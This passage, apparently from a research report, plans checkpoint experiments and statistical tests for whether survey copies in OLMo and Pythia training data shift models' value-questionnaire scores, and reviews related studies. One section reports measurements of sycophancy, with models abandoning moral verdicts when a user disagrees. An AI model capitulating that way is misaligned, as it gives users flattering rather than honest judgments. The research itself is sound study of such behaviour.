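Four reruns of OLMo 2's midtraining would start from the same checkpoint and use the same seed. The first would include version 1 of every survey, and the second would include version 2. In the third, two randomly chosen surveys for each value would have high averages and the other two would have low averages. The fourth would swap which surveys have high and low averages. The official run, which has no inserted surveys, would be the control.

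Comparing the first run with the official one would show the effect of the items alone, and comparing the second with the first would show the effect of adding the key. The difference between the third and fourth runs would show whether the model's answers follow the published averages. Both runs would use the same wording, layout and number of copies, so a general preference for agreeing couldn't explain the difference. Each value would also have as many high averages as low ones, which should limit any overall change in the model's disposition.

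If the score difference between the third and fourth runs had a standard deviation of 0.4 points across surveys (an invented figure), about 34 surveys would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points, so 40 would leave a small margin. With 40 surveys, sixteen copies of each page at 400 tokens per page would total only 256,000 tokens per run. If all the copies of a survey fell between two neighbouring checkpoints, and different surveys used different intervals, the experiment would also measure the effect of timing.

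The experimenter should first use the generous and selfish personas to check that the model can answer a questionnaire. If a 1B model fails, she needs a larger one. She would then test the checkpoints on the original items, on paraphrases and on recall. At the speed of the Hubble runs, four runs of 50 billion tokens would take about 2,300 GPU-hours for a 1B model and 15,000 for an 8B model.

Two more runs could test whether published averages also change a model's disposition. The benevolence surveys would all report high averages in one run and low averages in the other. If the two models then gave different advice in everyday dilemmas that don't resemble a survey, the averages would have changed more than just the survey score.

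## Relating exposure counts to score changes

For each item and each interval between checkpoints, the researcher now has a count of new copies and a change in score. A simple correlation between the two would mix the effect of exposure to the survey with other effects of training. A regression can remove some of these other effects, and its standard error shows how large the exposure effect must be to be detectable with a survey of ordinary length.

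### A regression for items and intervals

Let Δ*S*ᵢₜ be the change in item *i*'s score over interval *t*, in scored points and averaged over prompt frames and answer orders. Let Δ*E*ᵢₜ be the number of new copies of the item in that interval. The simplest useful model is

Δ*S*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β Δ*E*ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- αᵢ, the item effect, is the item's own average drift per interval. It absorbs slow changes unrelated to when the copies appear, such as those caused by a topic that comes up throughout the corpus.
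- γₜ, the interval effect, is the change that all items share in interval *t*. It absorbs a general shift towards agreeing, or the effect of a new data mix.
- β is the number of points the score changes with each new copy.
- εᵢₜ, the error, is everything else, including prompt noise, chance differences between runs and other text that affects only this item.

Suppose item 12 usually rises by 0.01 points per interval, all items rise by 0.05 in this interval, and β is 0.03. With two new copies, the model predicts a rise of 0.01 + 0.05 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.12.

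A single interval effect is too crude for a value survey. Format learning raises scores on some values and lowers them on others, and text that praises kindness may raise benevolence without changing power. A separate interval effect for each dimension accounts for these differences by comparing exposed items only with unexposed items of the same dimension. However, most values in the 21-item PVQ have just two items, and a page with the whole questionnaire leaves no items unexposed. The researcher then needs newly written items for the same values as controls.

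Pages with an answer key should have their own β, because including bare lists of items would dilute the effect of the keys.

### Difference-in-differences on Pythia

With two checkpoints, and items that have either one new copy or none, β is simply the exposed items' average change minus the unexposed items' average change. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. Lesci and colleagues used it to measure how well Pythia models remember their training text:

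effect = (trained text after − trained text before) − (untrained text after − untrained text before)

They sampled 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 validation sequences that the models had never trained on, and computed the log-probability of each at 96 checkpoints. The main advantage of this design is that it allows the two groups to start at different levels. If survey items are easier to predict than the control text at the start, the subtraction removes that difference.

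The design requires two assumptions. Parallel trends means that both groups would have changed by the same amount on average without the training. No anticipation means that text has no effect before the model trains on it.

Lesci and colleagues found that larger models remember more and for longer. The 70-million-parameter model had no lasting memory of the sequences. In the others, the memory stopped fading after about 25,000 steps. Results for the 410-million-parameter model largely predicted those for the 12-billion-parameter one, because the pattern across training steps was similar between sizes. At least for recall, a researcher could therefore use a small model to choose which intervals to test in a large one.

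Lesci and colleagues detected the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model when they measured log-probability, but mostly missed it when they counted how often the model's top prediction was the correct next token. This is another reason to use a survey item's expected score instead of its most likely answer.

Parallel trends is a safe assumption for Pythia's sequences, because the model trains on them in shuffled order. It's less safe for survey items, because although the timing of a survey page is also random, psychologists and website owners decided which pages would exist. Items with a copy later in the run are therefore better controls than items with no copies anywhere.

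Accuracy can improve at different rates for different groups of test items. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) found almost no difference in accuracy between items labelled "high" and "low" at the earliest Pythia and OLMo checkpoints (a gap of −0.008 after adjusting for guessing). At the final checkpoints of all six models in the study, the high group was ahead by 0.073 on average. If one group of survey items had more copies and also improved faster for another reason, a difference-in-differences estimate would attribute the whole gap to the copies.

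The item effect αᵢ corrects for this only if each item drifts at a constant rate. A score that follows the logarithm of the training tokens rises as much between 10 and 20 billion tokens as between 100 and 200 billion, so a constant rate is too low for the early intervals and too high for the late ones. Comparing each exposure only with neighbouring intervals reduces the problem.

The no-anticipation assumption is easy to check because exposed and unexposed items should change equally in the interval before the page appears in training. In their OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues found that inserted documents and their partners differed by at most 0.0011 in log-probability per token at the last checkpoint before insertion. If exposed and unexposed survey items already diverge before the page appears, either the trends were not parallel or the search missed an earlier copy.

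### What each explanation predicts

The regression estimates how much more scores changed on exposed items than on unexposed items. It does not show whether the model memorised answers or changed its disposition, so the researcher has to compare several measurements to find out.

| Measurement | Contamination by a page with answers | Change in disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed items, original wording | Move towards the answers on the page | Move towards the favoured value |
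| Unexposed items of the same dimension | Move less, or not at all | Move about as much |
| Paraphrases of exposed items | Move less than the originals | Move about as much |
| Recall of exposed items | Rises after the page | Doesn't rise specifically |
| Behaviour outside the survey | Doesn't change | Changes in the same direction |

*ConStat* (2024) compares a model's performance on a benchmark with its performance on several reference benchmarks to distinguish contamination tied to the exact wording, the particular questions, or the benchmark as a whole. For the PVQ, the corresponding references would be paraphrased portraits, new portraits for the same values, and a different value survey.

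The paraphrase row is the least reliable. *LeakScale* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma and Mistral models on SQL and Python tasks and, for each family of tasks, compared a model trained on that family with one trained on other families. Exposure still raised accuracy when the tasks were reformulated, by 6.28 points on average in one reformulation and 4.05 in the other. Like the MuSR results, this means that similar score changes on the original and paraphrased items don't rule out contamination.

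Behaviour outside the survey is more informative but also has limits. A model could learn from a survey's published averages that most people value benevolence, and then give kinder advice. The leak would then have caused a real change in disposition, and both columns of the table would be partly right.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a page quotes 15 items from a 40-item survey along with their average answers, all of which are higher than the model's own. The other 25 items measure the same dimensions and have no copies in the interval. After the model trains on the page, its scores have changed as follows:

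| Items | Average change |
|---|---|
| Exposed, original wording | +0.40 |
| Unexposed, original wording | +0.30 |
| Exposed, paraphrased | +0.31 |

The exposed items rose by 0.40 points and the unexposed items by 0.30, so only 0.10 of the rise is specific to exposure. The paraphrases rose by almost the same amount as the unexposed items, which suggests that most of that 0.10 is tied to the original wording. The other 0.30 could come from a change in disposition or from format learning, and the persona test would help distinguish the two.

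All of this interpretation depends on a difference of 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. If the changes in individual items have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the standard error of the difference is

SE = 0.6 × √(1/15 + 1/25) ≈ 0.20

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.48, so the data are compatible with no effect, with an effect almost five times the estimate, and with exposure having lowered the scores. If the true effect were 0.10, a standard test at the 5% level would detect it only about 8% of the time.

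An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.55 points here, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Detecting an effect of 0.10 points would take about 30 times as many items, or 1,200, far more than any questionnaire has.

Comparing each exposed item with its own paraphrase is more precise, because much of the score change unrelated to exposure is common to both versions. If their changes have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.6 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 0.38. With 15 items, the standard error falls to about 0.10, so the observed gap of 0.09 would still not be significant. This comparison also measures only the part of the effect that doesn't spread to paraphrases.

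Detecting recall takes much less data than detecting a change in survey answers. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, one copy raised or lowered log-probability by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, so a few document pairs were enough. The survey effect in this example is 0.10 / 0.6, or 0.17 standard deviations. A researcher may therefore find clear evidence that a model has memorized a survey without being able to tell whether the model's answers changed.

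### What pooling would gain

A researcher can add data from other surveys, other training runs or other checkpoints. Adding surveys helps least. Converting the 40 PVQ items, the 44 BFI items and the 30 scored MFQ items to a common scale gives 114 items to analyze together. If the proportion of exposed items stays the same, the standard error falls from 0.20 to 0.12. Pooling also assumes that one β fits all three surveys, although they use different answer scales and their items probably appear on different kinds of pages.

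Other training runs can help much more, depending on their data order. Suppose the variance of 0.36 (0.6 squared) consists of 0.12 from differences between items that recur in every run and 0.24 from chance differences between runs. Averaging ten runs with the same data order reduces only the second part, to 0.024, which gives a standard error of 0.12.

When the data order differs between runs, the page falls in a different interval in each run. The researcher can compare an item's score change in the run that has just trained on the page with its change over the same steps in the nine other runs. Each item then serves as its own control, as each task family does in *LeakScale*, so the recurring differences between items cancel out. Subtracting the same comparison for the unexposed items removes any general shift in that run. With one copy of the page in each run, the standard error falls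 to about 0.05.

| Design | Standard error | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| One run, 40 items | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| One run, 114 items from three surveys | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Ten runs, same data order, 40 items | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Ten runs, different data orders, 40 items | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Even the best of these designs would probably miss an effect of 0.10 about half the time. The Pythia models with ten training runs may also be too small to answer a questionnaire.

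More checkpoints from the same run add much less than their number suggests. A 40-item survey at 143 intervals gives 5,720 score changes, but each checkpoint inherits its weights from the previous one, so chance deviations carry over. If *n* checkpoints have errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is as precise as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent checkpoints. For ten checkpoints with a correlation of 0.8, this is 1.2.

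Changes in neighbouring intervals also share a checkpoint. If the score at step 40,000 happens to be 0.2 too high, the change before it will be 0.2 too large and the change after it 0.2 too small. Ordinary regression treats these two changes as independent observations.

Averaging over a few checkpoints is still worthwhile. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), differences of a few points on a grammar test were smaller than the variation between checkpoints of a single run. Changing which checkpoints were averaged reversed the sign of the difference in five or six of 12 model pairs. A survey researcher should therefore choose the averaging window before looking at the scores. The window should also be short, because the effect of training on a page can fade within a few thousand steps.

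Items from the same page aren't independent either. If the errors of the 15 exposed items in the example had a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error would rise from 0.20 to 0.27. To estimate uncertainty, Lesci and colleagues repeatedly perturbed the data, using a bootstrap that allows for dependence between checkpoints and between groups of training batches. For a survey, the researcher should resample whole pages, with all their items and checkpoints, instead of individual score changes.

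A simpler test uses the random shuffle. The researcher computes the difference between exposed and unexposed items for the interval that contains the page, then repeats this for the same items in every interval without survey pages. If the page had no effect, its interval should be no more likely than any other to show the largest difference. With 40 comparable intervals as controls, it would rank first by chance with a probability of 1 in 41, or 2.4%. The intervals should come from a similar part of the run, since scores may change faster early in training.

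### Popular items and popular topics

Widely copied items often concern widely discussed topics. A portrait about helping others may appear in many papers because it is an easy example to understand, and the web also has a lot of other text about helping people. If the model scores higher on items with more copies, the cause could be the copies or the other text on the same topics.

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) asked whether Olmo 3 judges people, places, organisations, artworks and products to be popular because their names occur often in the training data. There was no public index of the pretraining data, so they used infini-gram to index all three stages, a total of 7.4 trillion tokens. This took 16 machines seven days and produced an index of about 50 terabytes, so a well-equipped group can build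 its own.

The study randomly chose 5,000 entities of each type, then kept the 200 with the lowest counts in the training data and the 200 with the highest, for a total of 2,000. A 7B and a 32B model rated each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000, and also chose the more popular of two entities. A statistical model turned the pairwise choices into a ranking. The table shows the average rank correlation of each measure with the entities' training data counts.

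| Entities | Wikipedia page views | 7B, ratings | 7B, pairs | 32B, ratings | 32B, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Lowest counts | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Highest counts | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the training data shapes the models' judgements more than real-world popularity does. The table only partly supports this, because it shows how closely the judgements and the page views each follow the counts but omits the correlation between judgements and page views, which the conclusion requires. If that correlation were, hypothetically, 0.75 for the 32B model's pairwise choices, controlling for page views would reduce the correlation between choices and counts from 0.80 to about 0.53. Some confounding would still remain, because page views are an imperfect measure of popularity.

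The selection of entities also inflates the correlations in the first row. It leaves out the middle 92% of each type, so even a crude ability to distinguish famous entities from obscure ones produces a high correlation. Within the low-count group, no average correlation exceeds 0.31. Survey items probably differ much less in their counts than these two groups do, so their correlations are likely to be weaker.

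Mozafari and colleagues measured exposure as a corpus count and tested only finished models, so they couldn't use the timing of the copies to separate the effect of the names from the effect of popularity. A checkpoint study can do this for rare items, because shuffling the training data spreads text about helping people almost evenly over the intervals between checkpoints, while the few survey pages fall in only some of those intervals. For very common items, most of the information comes from comparisons between items, where the confounding is worst.

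In those comparisons, the researcher should at least control for the topic's frequency, for example by counting how often ordinary phrases about helping people appear outside survey pages. Cumulative exposure and the model's general abilities both increase over training, so regressing score *levels* on cumulative exposure would show a strong association for almost any item whose score rises over time. Regressing changes instead, with interval effects, removes the shared part of this trend.

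The popularity study also suggests asking for pairwise choices instead of ratings. The 7B model's choices correlated more strongly with the counts (0.74) than its ratings did (0.61). Asking which of two PVQ portraits a person resembles more might also reveal smaller changes, and a 40-item survey has only 780 possible pairs. But this would be a different test from the published survey, so the researcher should report it separately.

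### Fixing the direction before seeing the scores

A published average can raise the score on one item and lower it on another. Suppose a page raises the scores on eight items by 0.2 points and lowers those on seven others by 0.2. The average change across the 15 items is 0.013 points, so the basic regression would show almost no effect even though every score had changed.

The regression should therefore include the answer given on the page. If *m*ᵢ is that answer in scored points and *S*ᵢ is the model's score before the interval, the exposure term becomes

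β Δ*E*ᵢₜ (*m*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ)

Here β is the share of the gap that each copy closes. Suppose β is 0.05. If the model scores 3.6 on item 12, which has a published average of 4.84, one copy raises the score by 0.06. If it scores 4.2 on the item about being rich, which has an average of 3.1, one copy lowers the score by about the same amount.

The researcher has to record *m*ᵢ from the matched document before looking at the score changes, ideally by having someone else read the pages. Otherwise almost any change can look like contamination, because a rise could be attributed to a textbook's praise of benevolence and a fall to a low average in some sample. Testing ten values separately at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent, and choosing explanations afterwards raises that chance.

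The prediction should also include any errors on the page, such as the wrong security average in the GESIS norms. A shift towards the error would be unusually good evidence that the page influenced the scores, because a change in disposition would not be expected to move them towards it.

Using the starting score in the formula makes the estimate vulnerable to regression to the mean. If *S*ᵢ happens to be too high at one checkpoint, it will probably be lower at the next, which looks like movement towards the average. This happens to unexposed items too, so the formula needs a separate gap term that applies to all items. The researcher can also measure the starting score with one set of prompts and the change with another, although this removes only the noise that comes from the prompts.

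### Choosing a match rule by its effect

The size of β also depends on what counts as a match. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared match rules by asking which ones flag the questions that models do better on. They define the estimated performance gain as

gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the questions not flagged

They divide the gain by its standard error to get a *z*-score, and use the match threshold with the highest *z*. For example, suppose a model answers 55% of 1,000 questions correctly, but 50% of the 600 that a threshold leaves unflagged. The gain is 5 points, the standard error is about 2 points, and *z* is about 2.5.

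Singh and colleagues tested four rules for measuring how much a benchmark question overlaps with the training corpus, using 13 benchmarks, four Llama models and three Pythia models. The best rule takes the longest passage that a question shares with the corpus and divides its length by the length of the question. With this rule, they found a significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other three rules, which add up all the matching pieces. Shorter minimum matches also worked better. Rules that required more than eight matching tokens, or more than one occurrence in the corpus, generally missed questions that the models did better on.

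The estimated gains reached 18 and 25 percentage points on two benchmarks for the largest Llama model, but were roughly 2 to 8 points for the larger Pythia models where there was an effect. On Social IQa, a test of everyday social situations, the rules flagged up to about half the questions as overlapping with the training data, but no model scored measurably better on them. Overlap can therefore be common without measurably raising scores.

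A survey researcher could replace the performance gain with how far a model's scores move towards the answers on the matched pages, and choose the rule that best predicts that movement. The Pythia results make this a natural place to start, but the thresholds wouldn't carry over to survey items. An eight-token match covers about a third of a PVQ portrait, and many BFI items have fewer than eight tokens once their shared opening is removed.

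Choosing a rule by its effect is partly circular, because it assumes that contamination changes scores. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show that contamination has no effect. The method is also correlational, so a poor rule may flag the easier questions. It fails when a rule flags almost all the questions or almost none, which would be common with surveys because one page often contains every item.

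Trying many rules also creates false positives. With 20 independent rules and no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level. The researcher should choose the rule using one survey or model and test it on another. The test should use new items even if the second model is a different Pythia size, because the Pythia sizes trained on the same pages in the same order.

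### Comparing original and deduplicated Pythia

The paired Pythia runs, whose training data differ in whether near-duplicates were removed, seem to offer a way to test whether copies of a survey affect its scores. If they do, the two models should differ most on the items that lost the most copies in deduplication.

Deduplication can also increase an item's exposure, however, because training covers only about 90% of the full Pile but goes through the deduplicated version about 1.45 times. An item's expected exposure falls from 45 to 1.45 if it has 50 copies in the full Pile and one in the deduplicated version, but rises from 0.9 to 1.45 if it has a single copy in both. The comparison therefore needs each item's actual exposure in both runs.

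The procedure may also remove fewer copies than expected, because it looks for documents that are similar as a whole. Two copies of a university handout will probably count as near-duplicates, but two theses that print the same questionnaire in an appendix probably won't.

The bigger problem is that deduplication changed the rest of the corpus too. It removed repeated news stories, licences and web pages, and made the model reread much of what was left. Either change could affect values or the ability to answer a questionnaire. Newly written items can absorb part of this. The researcher takes the difference between the two models on the widely copied items and subtracts their difference on the new items:

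effect = (original − deduplicated, copied items) − (original − deduplicated, new items)

This still assumes that, apart from removing survey copies, deduplication affected both kinds of item equally. That is doubtful, since deduplication also changed the amount of other text about popular topics. The eight model sizes also aren't independent tests. They were all trained on the same two corpora in the same two orders, so a quirk of one corpus would appear at every size.

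Dates are also harder to use. Lesci and colleagues point out that documents can fall in different sequences in the deduplicated run's second pass, so an item and its scoring key may share a sequence in one pass but not the other. They also left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints might not match the published data order. Dating survey pages for that model therefore requires confirming the order first.

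The paired models are therefore most useful for checking a result found within a single run. If the score on an item moves towards a published average after each dated copy, the model trained on the full Pile should also end up closer to that average than the deduplicated one, provided deduplication removed many copies of the item. A difference between the final models alone would be weak evidence, because any of the other text that deduplication removed could have caused it.

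## What studies of open models have found about values and training data

The full method has three steps: searching the training text for survey items, working out when in training the model was exposed to them, and scoring the model's values at successive checkpoints. No study found up to October 2026 combines all three, though several combine two. The studies that search training data look for political text in general or phrases from the model's own answers, not copies of the survey items.

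### Political text and political answers

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) combined a corpus search with a survey. The survey covers 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. Each question describes a case and offers two answers, one for and one against the Court's decision. Between 1,500 and 2,158 people answered each question.

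The team chose keywords for each case and used WIMBD to retrieve documents from five corpora. For a case about execution by lethal injection, the keywords included "lethal injection", "capital punishment" and the names of the parties, and the search found 206 documents in Dolma. Llama 3 70B rated each document from 1 (strongly against the decision) to 5 (strongly in favour), and the team used the average rating as the corpus's position on that case. On 80 documents that people also rated, the rank correlation between human and model ratings was 0.68.

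Eight chat models then answered each question 30 times. Their answers strongly reflected the leanings of the training corpora but did not correlate strongly with the opinions of the survey's respondents. Only two of the eight, both 7B OLMo models, were trained directly on the corpus used for comparison. For most of the others, the team had to use the nearest public corpus, such as RedPajama for Llama 3.

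The keywords retrieve text about the cases, so the result suggests that ordinary writing on a topic shapes the models' answers. However, the team didn't search the training data for the wording of the questions, so it can't rule out that the survey itself was in the data. It also tested only finished models, so it can't show when in training the leanings appeared.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled documents at random instead of selecting them by keyword. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Of the 473,837 documents sampled from Olmo 3's pretraining mix, 3.84% were left-leaning and 2.17% were right-leaning.

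A further classifier recorded whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. The training data's stance on a policy is

stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

where *S* is the number of supporting documents and *O* the number of opposing ones. With 60 supporting and 20 opposing documents, the stance is 0.5.

The researchers measured the models' stances with 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They wrote each statement in six versions, including three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They used 12 prompts for each version and sampled 30 answers per prompt, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. The last column of the table shows the correlation between the stances of the model and those in the data across the eight policies.

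| Training text | Model tested | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | Olmo 3 7B base | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino (midtraining) | Olmo 3 7B base | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning conversations | Olmo 3 7B after fine-tuning | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | Olmo 3 7B after preference tuning | 4.46 | 0.93 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 11B | 2.27 | 0.88 |
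| The Pile without near-duplicates | Pythia 12B | 2.55 | 0.66 |

The Pythia correlation is not statistically significant (95% interval −0.09 to 0.93). Ceron and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's many invalid answers, a problem that other surveys of the model may also face.

The other correlations are high, but they rest on only eight policies. They are also weak evidence of which text a model learned from, because the four pretraining corpora are so similar to one another (their average correlation is 0.96). If Olmo 3's stances correlate with Dolma 3 at 0.92, and another corpus correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.96, Olmo 3's correlation with that corpus must be at least 0.77, even though the model never trained on it. A model with the same broad left-leaning pattern would match any of these corpora fairly well.

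Ceron and colleagues describe their result as an association, not proof of a cause. It is useful here mainly because the statements came in several wordings and the documents were a random sample of ordinary training text, so familiarity with the exact wording of one statement would have limited influence on either number.

### Tracing moral answers back to training text

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to 13 models in six languages, then used OLMoTrace to search OLMo 2 32B's training data for text matching its responses. They traced 26,382 English responses and smaller sets in Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

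More than 90% of the documents retrieved for the English responses came from DCLM, the quality-filtered web corpus. This is weak evidence about where moral reasoning comes from, because DCLM makes up roughly 95% of OLMo 2's pretraining tokens by infini-gram's counts. Matches spread evenly over the text would give about the same result.

For English, 96.4% of the retrieved documents came from pretraining, 0.8% from midtraining and 2.8% from post-training. Text that the index assigns to midtraining or post-training makes up less than 0.8% of the index's tokens but supplied 3.6% of the retrieved documents, nearly five times its share.

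Farid and colleagues warn against concluding from these matches that the model learned its morals from later training data. That data contains many step-by-step explanations, which resemble the way a model writes out its reasoning, so the matches may reflect a shared style. The moral knowledge behind the answer may come from elsewhere. OLMoTrace's ranking would add to this effect because it favours similar vocabulary.

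The sources varied a lot between languages. DCLM supplied 72–78% of the documents for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish responses to one set of dilemmas, but about 51% for Chinese and 18% for Russian. Chinese responses had many more matches in StarCoder, a collection of computer code, and Russian ones had more in midtraining and post-training data. Most documents with a web address were in the language of the response, including about 97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. But for both Arabic and Hindi, most of the ten most frequent web addresses were in English.

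Despite these different sources, the reasoning was fairly similar across languages. In a separate analysis of Qwen 3.5 27B, arguments from consequences dominated in every language except Hindi, where arguments from duty came first. The models' verdicts varied more by language. On dilemmas judged by native speakers of each language, the models' agreement with the human labels was 0.75 in English and 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 is complete agreement.

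Only about 3.1% of the tokens in the English responses belonged to passages that matched the training data word for word. Correct and incorrect answers had almost the same overlap. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model abstracts from many texts instead of reproducing them.

Low overlap between the responses and the training data doesn't rule out contamination, because the test questions weren't traced. Some of the dilemmas come from ETHICS, a public labeled dataset. If OLMo 2 had trained on a scenario with the label "wrong", it could repeat that verdict and justify it in new words, and the overlap would still be low. To check for this, a researcher would have to search the training data for the scenarios themselves.

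The study also gave models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire but put the results in an appendix, citing earlier evidence that models' direct answers to psychological questionnaires can be unreliable.

### Moral distinctions form early in pretraining

None of these studies follows a model through pretraining. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) does so with 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, from step 0 to step 36,000. However, it measures the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text, instead of the model's answers.

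The study covers six moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For each one, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to tell moral sentences from neutral ones. The training data for each probe was 32 pairs of sentences, such as a sentence about harming someone and a neutral sentence of similar length and structure. Each trained probe defines a direction in the model's activation space, and the cosine similarity between two directions measures how similarly the model represents the two foundations.

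| Step | Average probe accuracy | Average similarity between foundations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 73% | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 87% | 0.31 |
| 5,000 | 97% | 0.34 |
| 36,000 | 96–98% | 0.29 |

By step 5,000, the model could distinguish moral from neutral sentences almost perfectly, and the six moral foundations shared a component but remained distinct. In the finished model, their average similarity was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. Emotion may account for part of the shared component, since moral sentences are often emotional and the study did not control for this.

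In an earlier run of the same analysis, Reblitz-Richardson processed the checkpoints in several batches without fixing the random seed used to train the probes. This produced a false pattern in which the similarity switched between about 0.38 and 0.28 and spiked at checkpoints whose step number was a multiple of 5,000. After a rerun with one fixed seed, the switching and the spikes disappeared, while the accuracy curve stayed the same.

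A researcher who knew that a survey page appeared in training just before step 15,000 could easily have mistaken one of these spikes for the page's effect. Survey scores computed directly from answer probabilities avoid this source of noise. If the scores come from sampled replies, the researcher should fix the seed and test the checkpoints in random order, so that a restart of the program can't line up with a stretch of training.

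A direction that separates care from neutral text doesn't show that the model favours care, because a model needs the same distinction to write a cruel character or summarise an article about cruelty.

### From moral concepts to survey answers

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) connected such directions to questionnaires in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They compared seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with their instruction-tuned versions. They computed a direction for each moral foundation (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) from about 200 short scenarios, then tested whether it separated out Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation.

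It did so in all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, although the separation in the weakest cases was only a little better than chance. Pretraining is therefore enough for a model to distinguish the five foundations.

Post-training changed these distinctions differently in each model family. Care became easier to separate in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity in Mistral 7B, while all five foundations became harder to separate in Qwen 2.5 7B. The developers used different post-training data and methods, so the study can't show which of these caused the differences.

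The researchers also added each direction to the model's activations while it answered the MFQ-2, a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose steadily as they strengthened the direction and fell when they reversed it. The same interventions shifted answers to the 21-item PVQ and a question about political ideology in the ways that moral psychology predicts.

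This is some of the better evidence that survey scores are connected to something broader than the survey. The directions came from everyday scenarios, yet adding them moved answers to PVQ items. A model that only reproduced memorised ratings would be unlikely to respond in this orderly way. But the experiment doesn't show what normally determines an answer. A memorised average could set the PVQ score, and the added direction could then push it up or down.

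Yu and colleagues did not search any training data.

### Moral verdicts under pressure, from pretraining to release

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* covers by far the most checkpoints, with 741 from 30 training histories, including 504 from pretraining. Huang and Cai measured how easily a model gives up a moral verdict when a user disagrees.

Their moral item bank has 240 short first-person accounts from ETHICS. In one, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers supply the model's first verdict, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", so every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then states the opposite opinion, questions the answer or makes a neutral remark. Finally, the model gives a second verdict, which the researchers read from the probabilities it assigns to "wrong" and "acceptable".

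One of their measures is

capitulation = (share of verdicts reversed after an opposing opinion) − (share reversed after a neutral remark)

The subtraction matters because weak checkpoints often change their verdict for no reason. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, 46% of verdicts changed after a neutral remark.

In the same model, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the training mix began to include example instructions. Apertus 8B stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at fine-tuning. Post-training raised capitulation in some models and lowered it in others, with a median change of 0.11. Answers to moral questions can therefore shift substantially after a change in the kind of training text, with no sign that the test items played a part. Some of the rise in Olmo 3 may also come from a better grasp of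 conversations, since its early checkpoints failed a comprehension check in the chat format.

The average doesn't show which items a model yields to pressure on. Huang and Cai therefore tested how well each checkpoint's pattern across the 240 items predicts the released model's pattern, beyond what its unpressured answers already predict. A value of 0 means the checkpoint's pattern adds nothing to the prediction, and 1 means it predicts the released model's pattern completely.

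| Checkpoint | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Olmo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| After preference tuning | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The two released models share a base but give way on different items. Most of this pattern appears during post-training, and fine-tuning seems to play an important part. In five other versions of Olmo 3 7B, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, the base predicted between 0.33 and 0.94 of the final pattern.

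Even neighbouring pretraining checkpoints shared little of this pattern, with median values between 0.01 and 0.13 in the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 sequences. This is a problem for any regression that depends on changes in single items. Ordinary survey answers may be more stable, because these values exclude whatever the unpressured answers predict.

The study measures yielding, not moral views, so it doesn't show whether a model became kinder or stricter. It also notes that 66 of its items are verbatim and that models may have seen them in training, but it doesn't confirm this. For the OLMo models, someone could search the training data for these items.

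### Which post-training stage sets expressed values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, controlled the post-training data themselves. They fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. They saved checkpoints every 500 or 100 steps.

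At each checkpoint, the model answered 550 open-ended questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the topic, and its labels matched human judgements for 92% of a sample of 100 answers.

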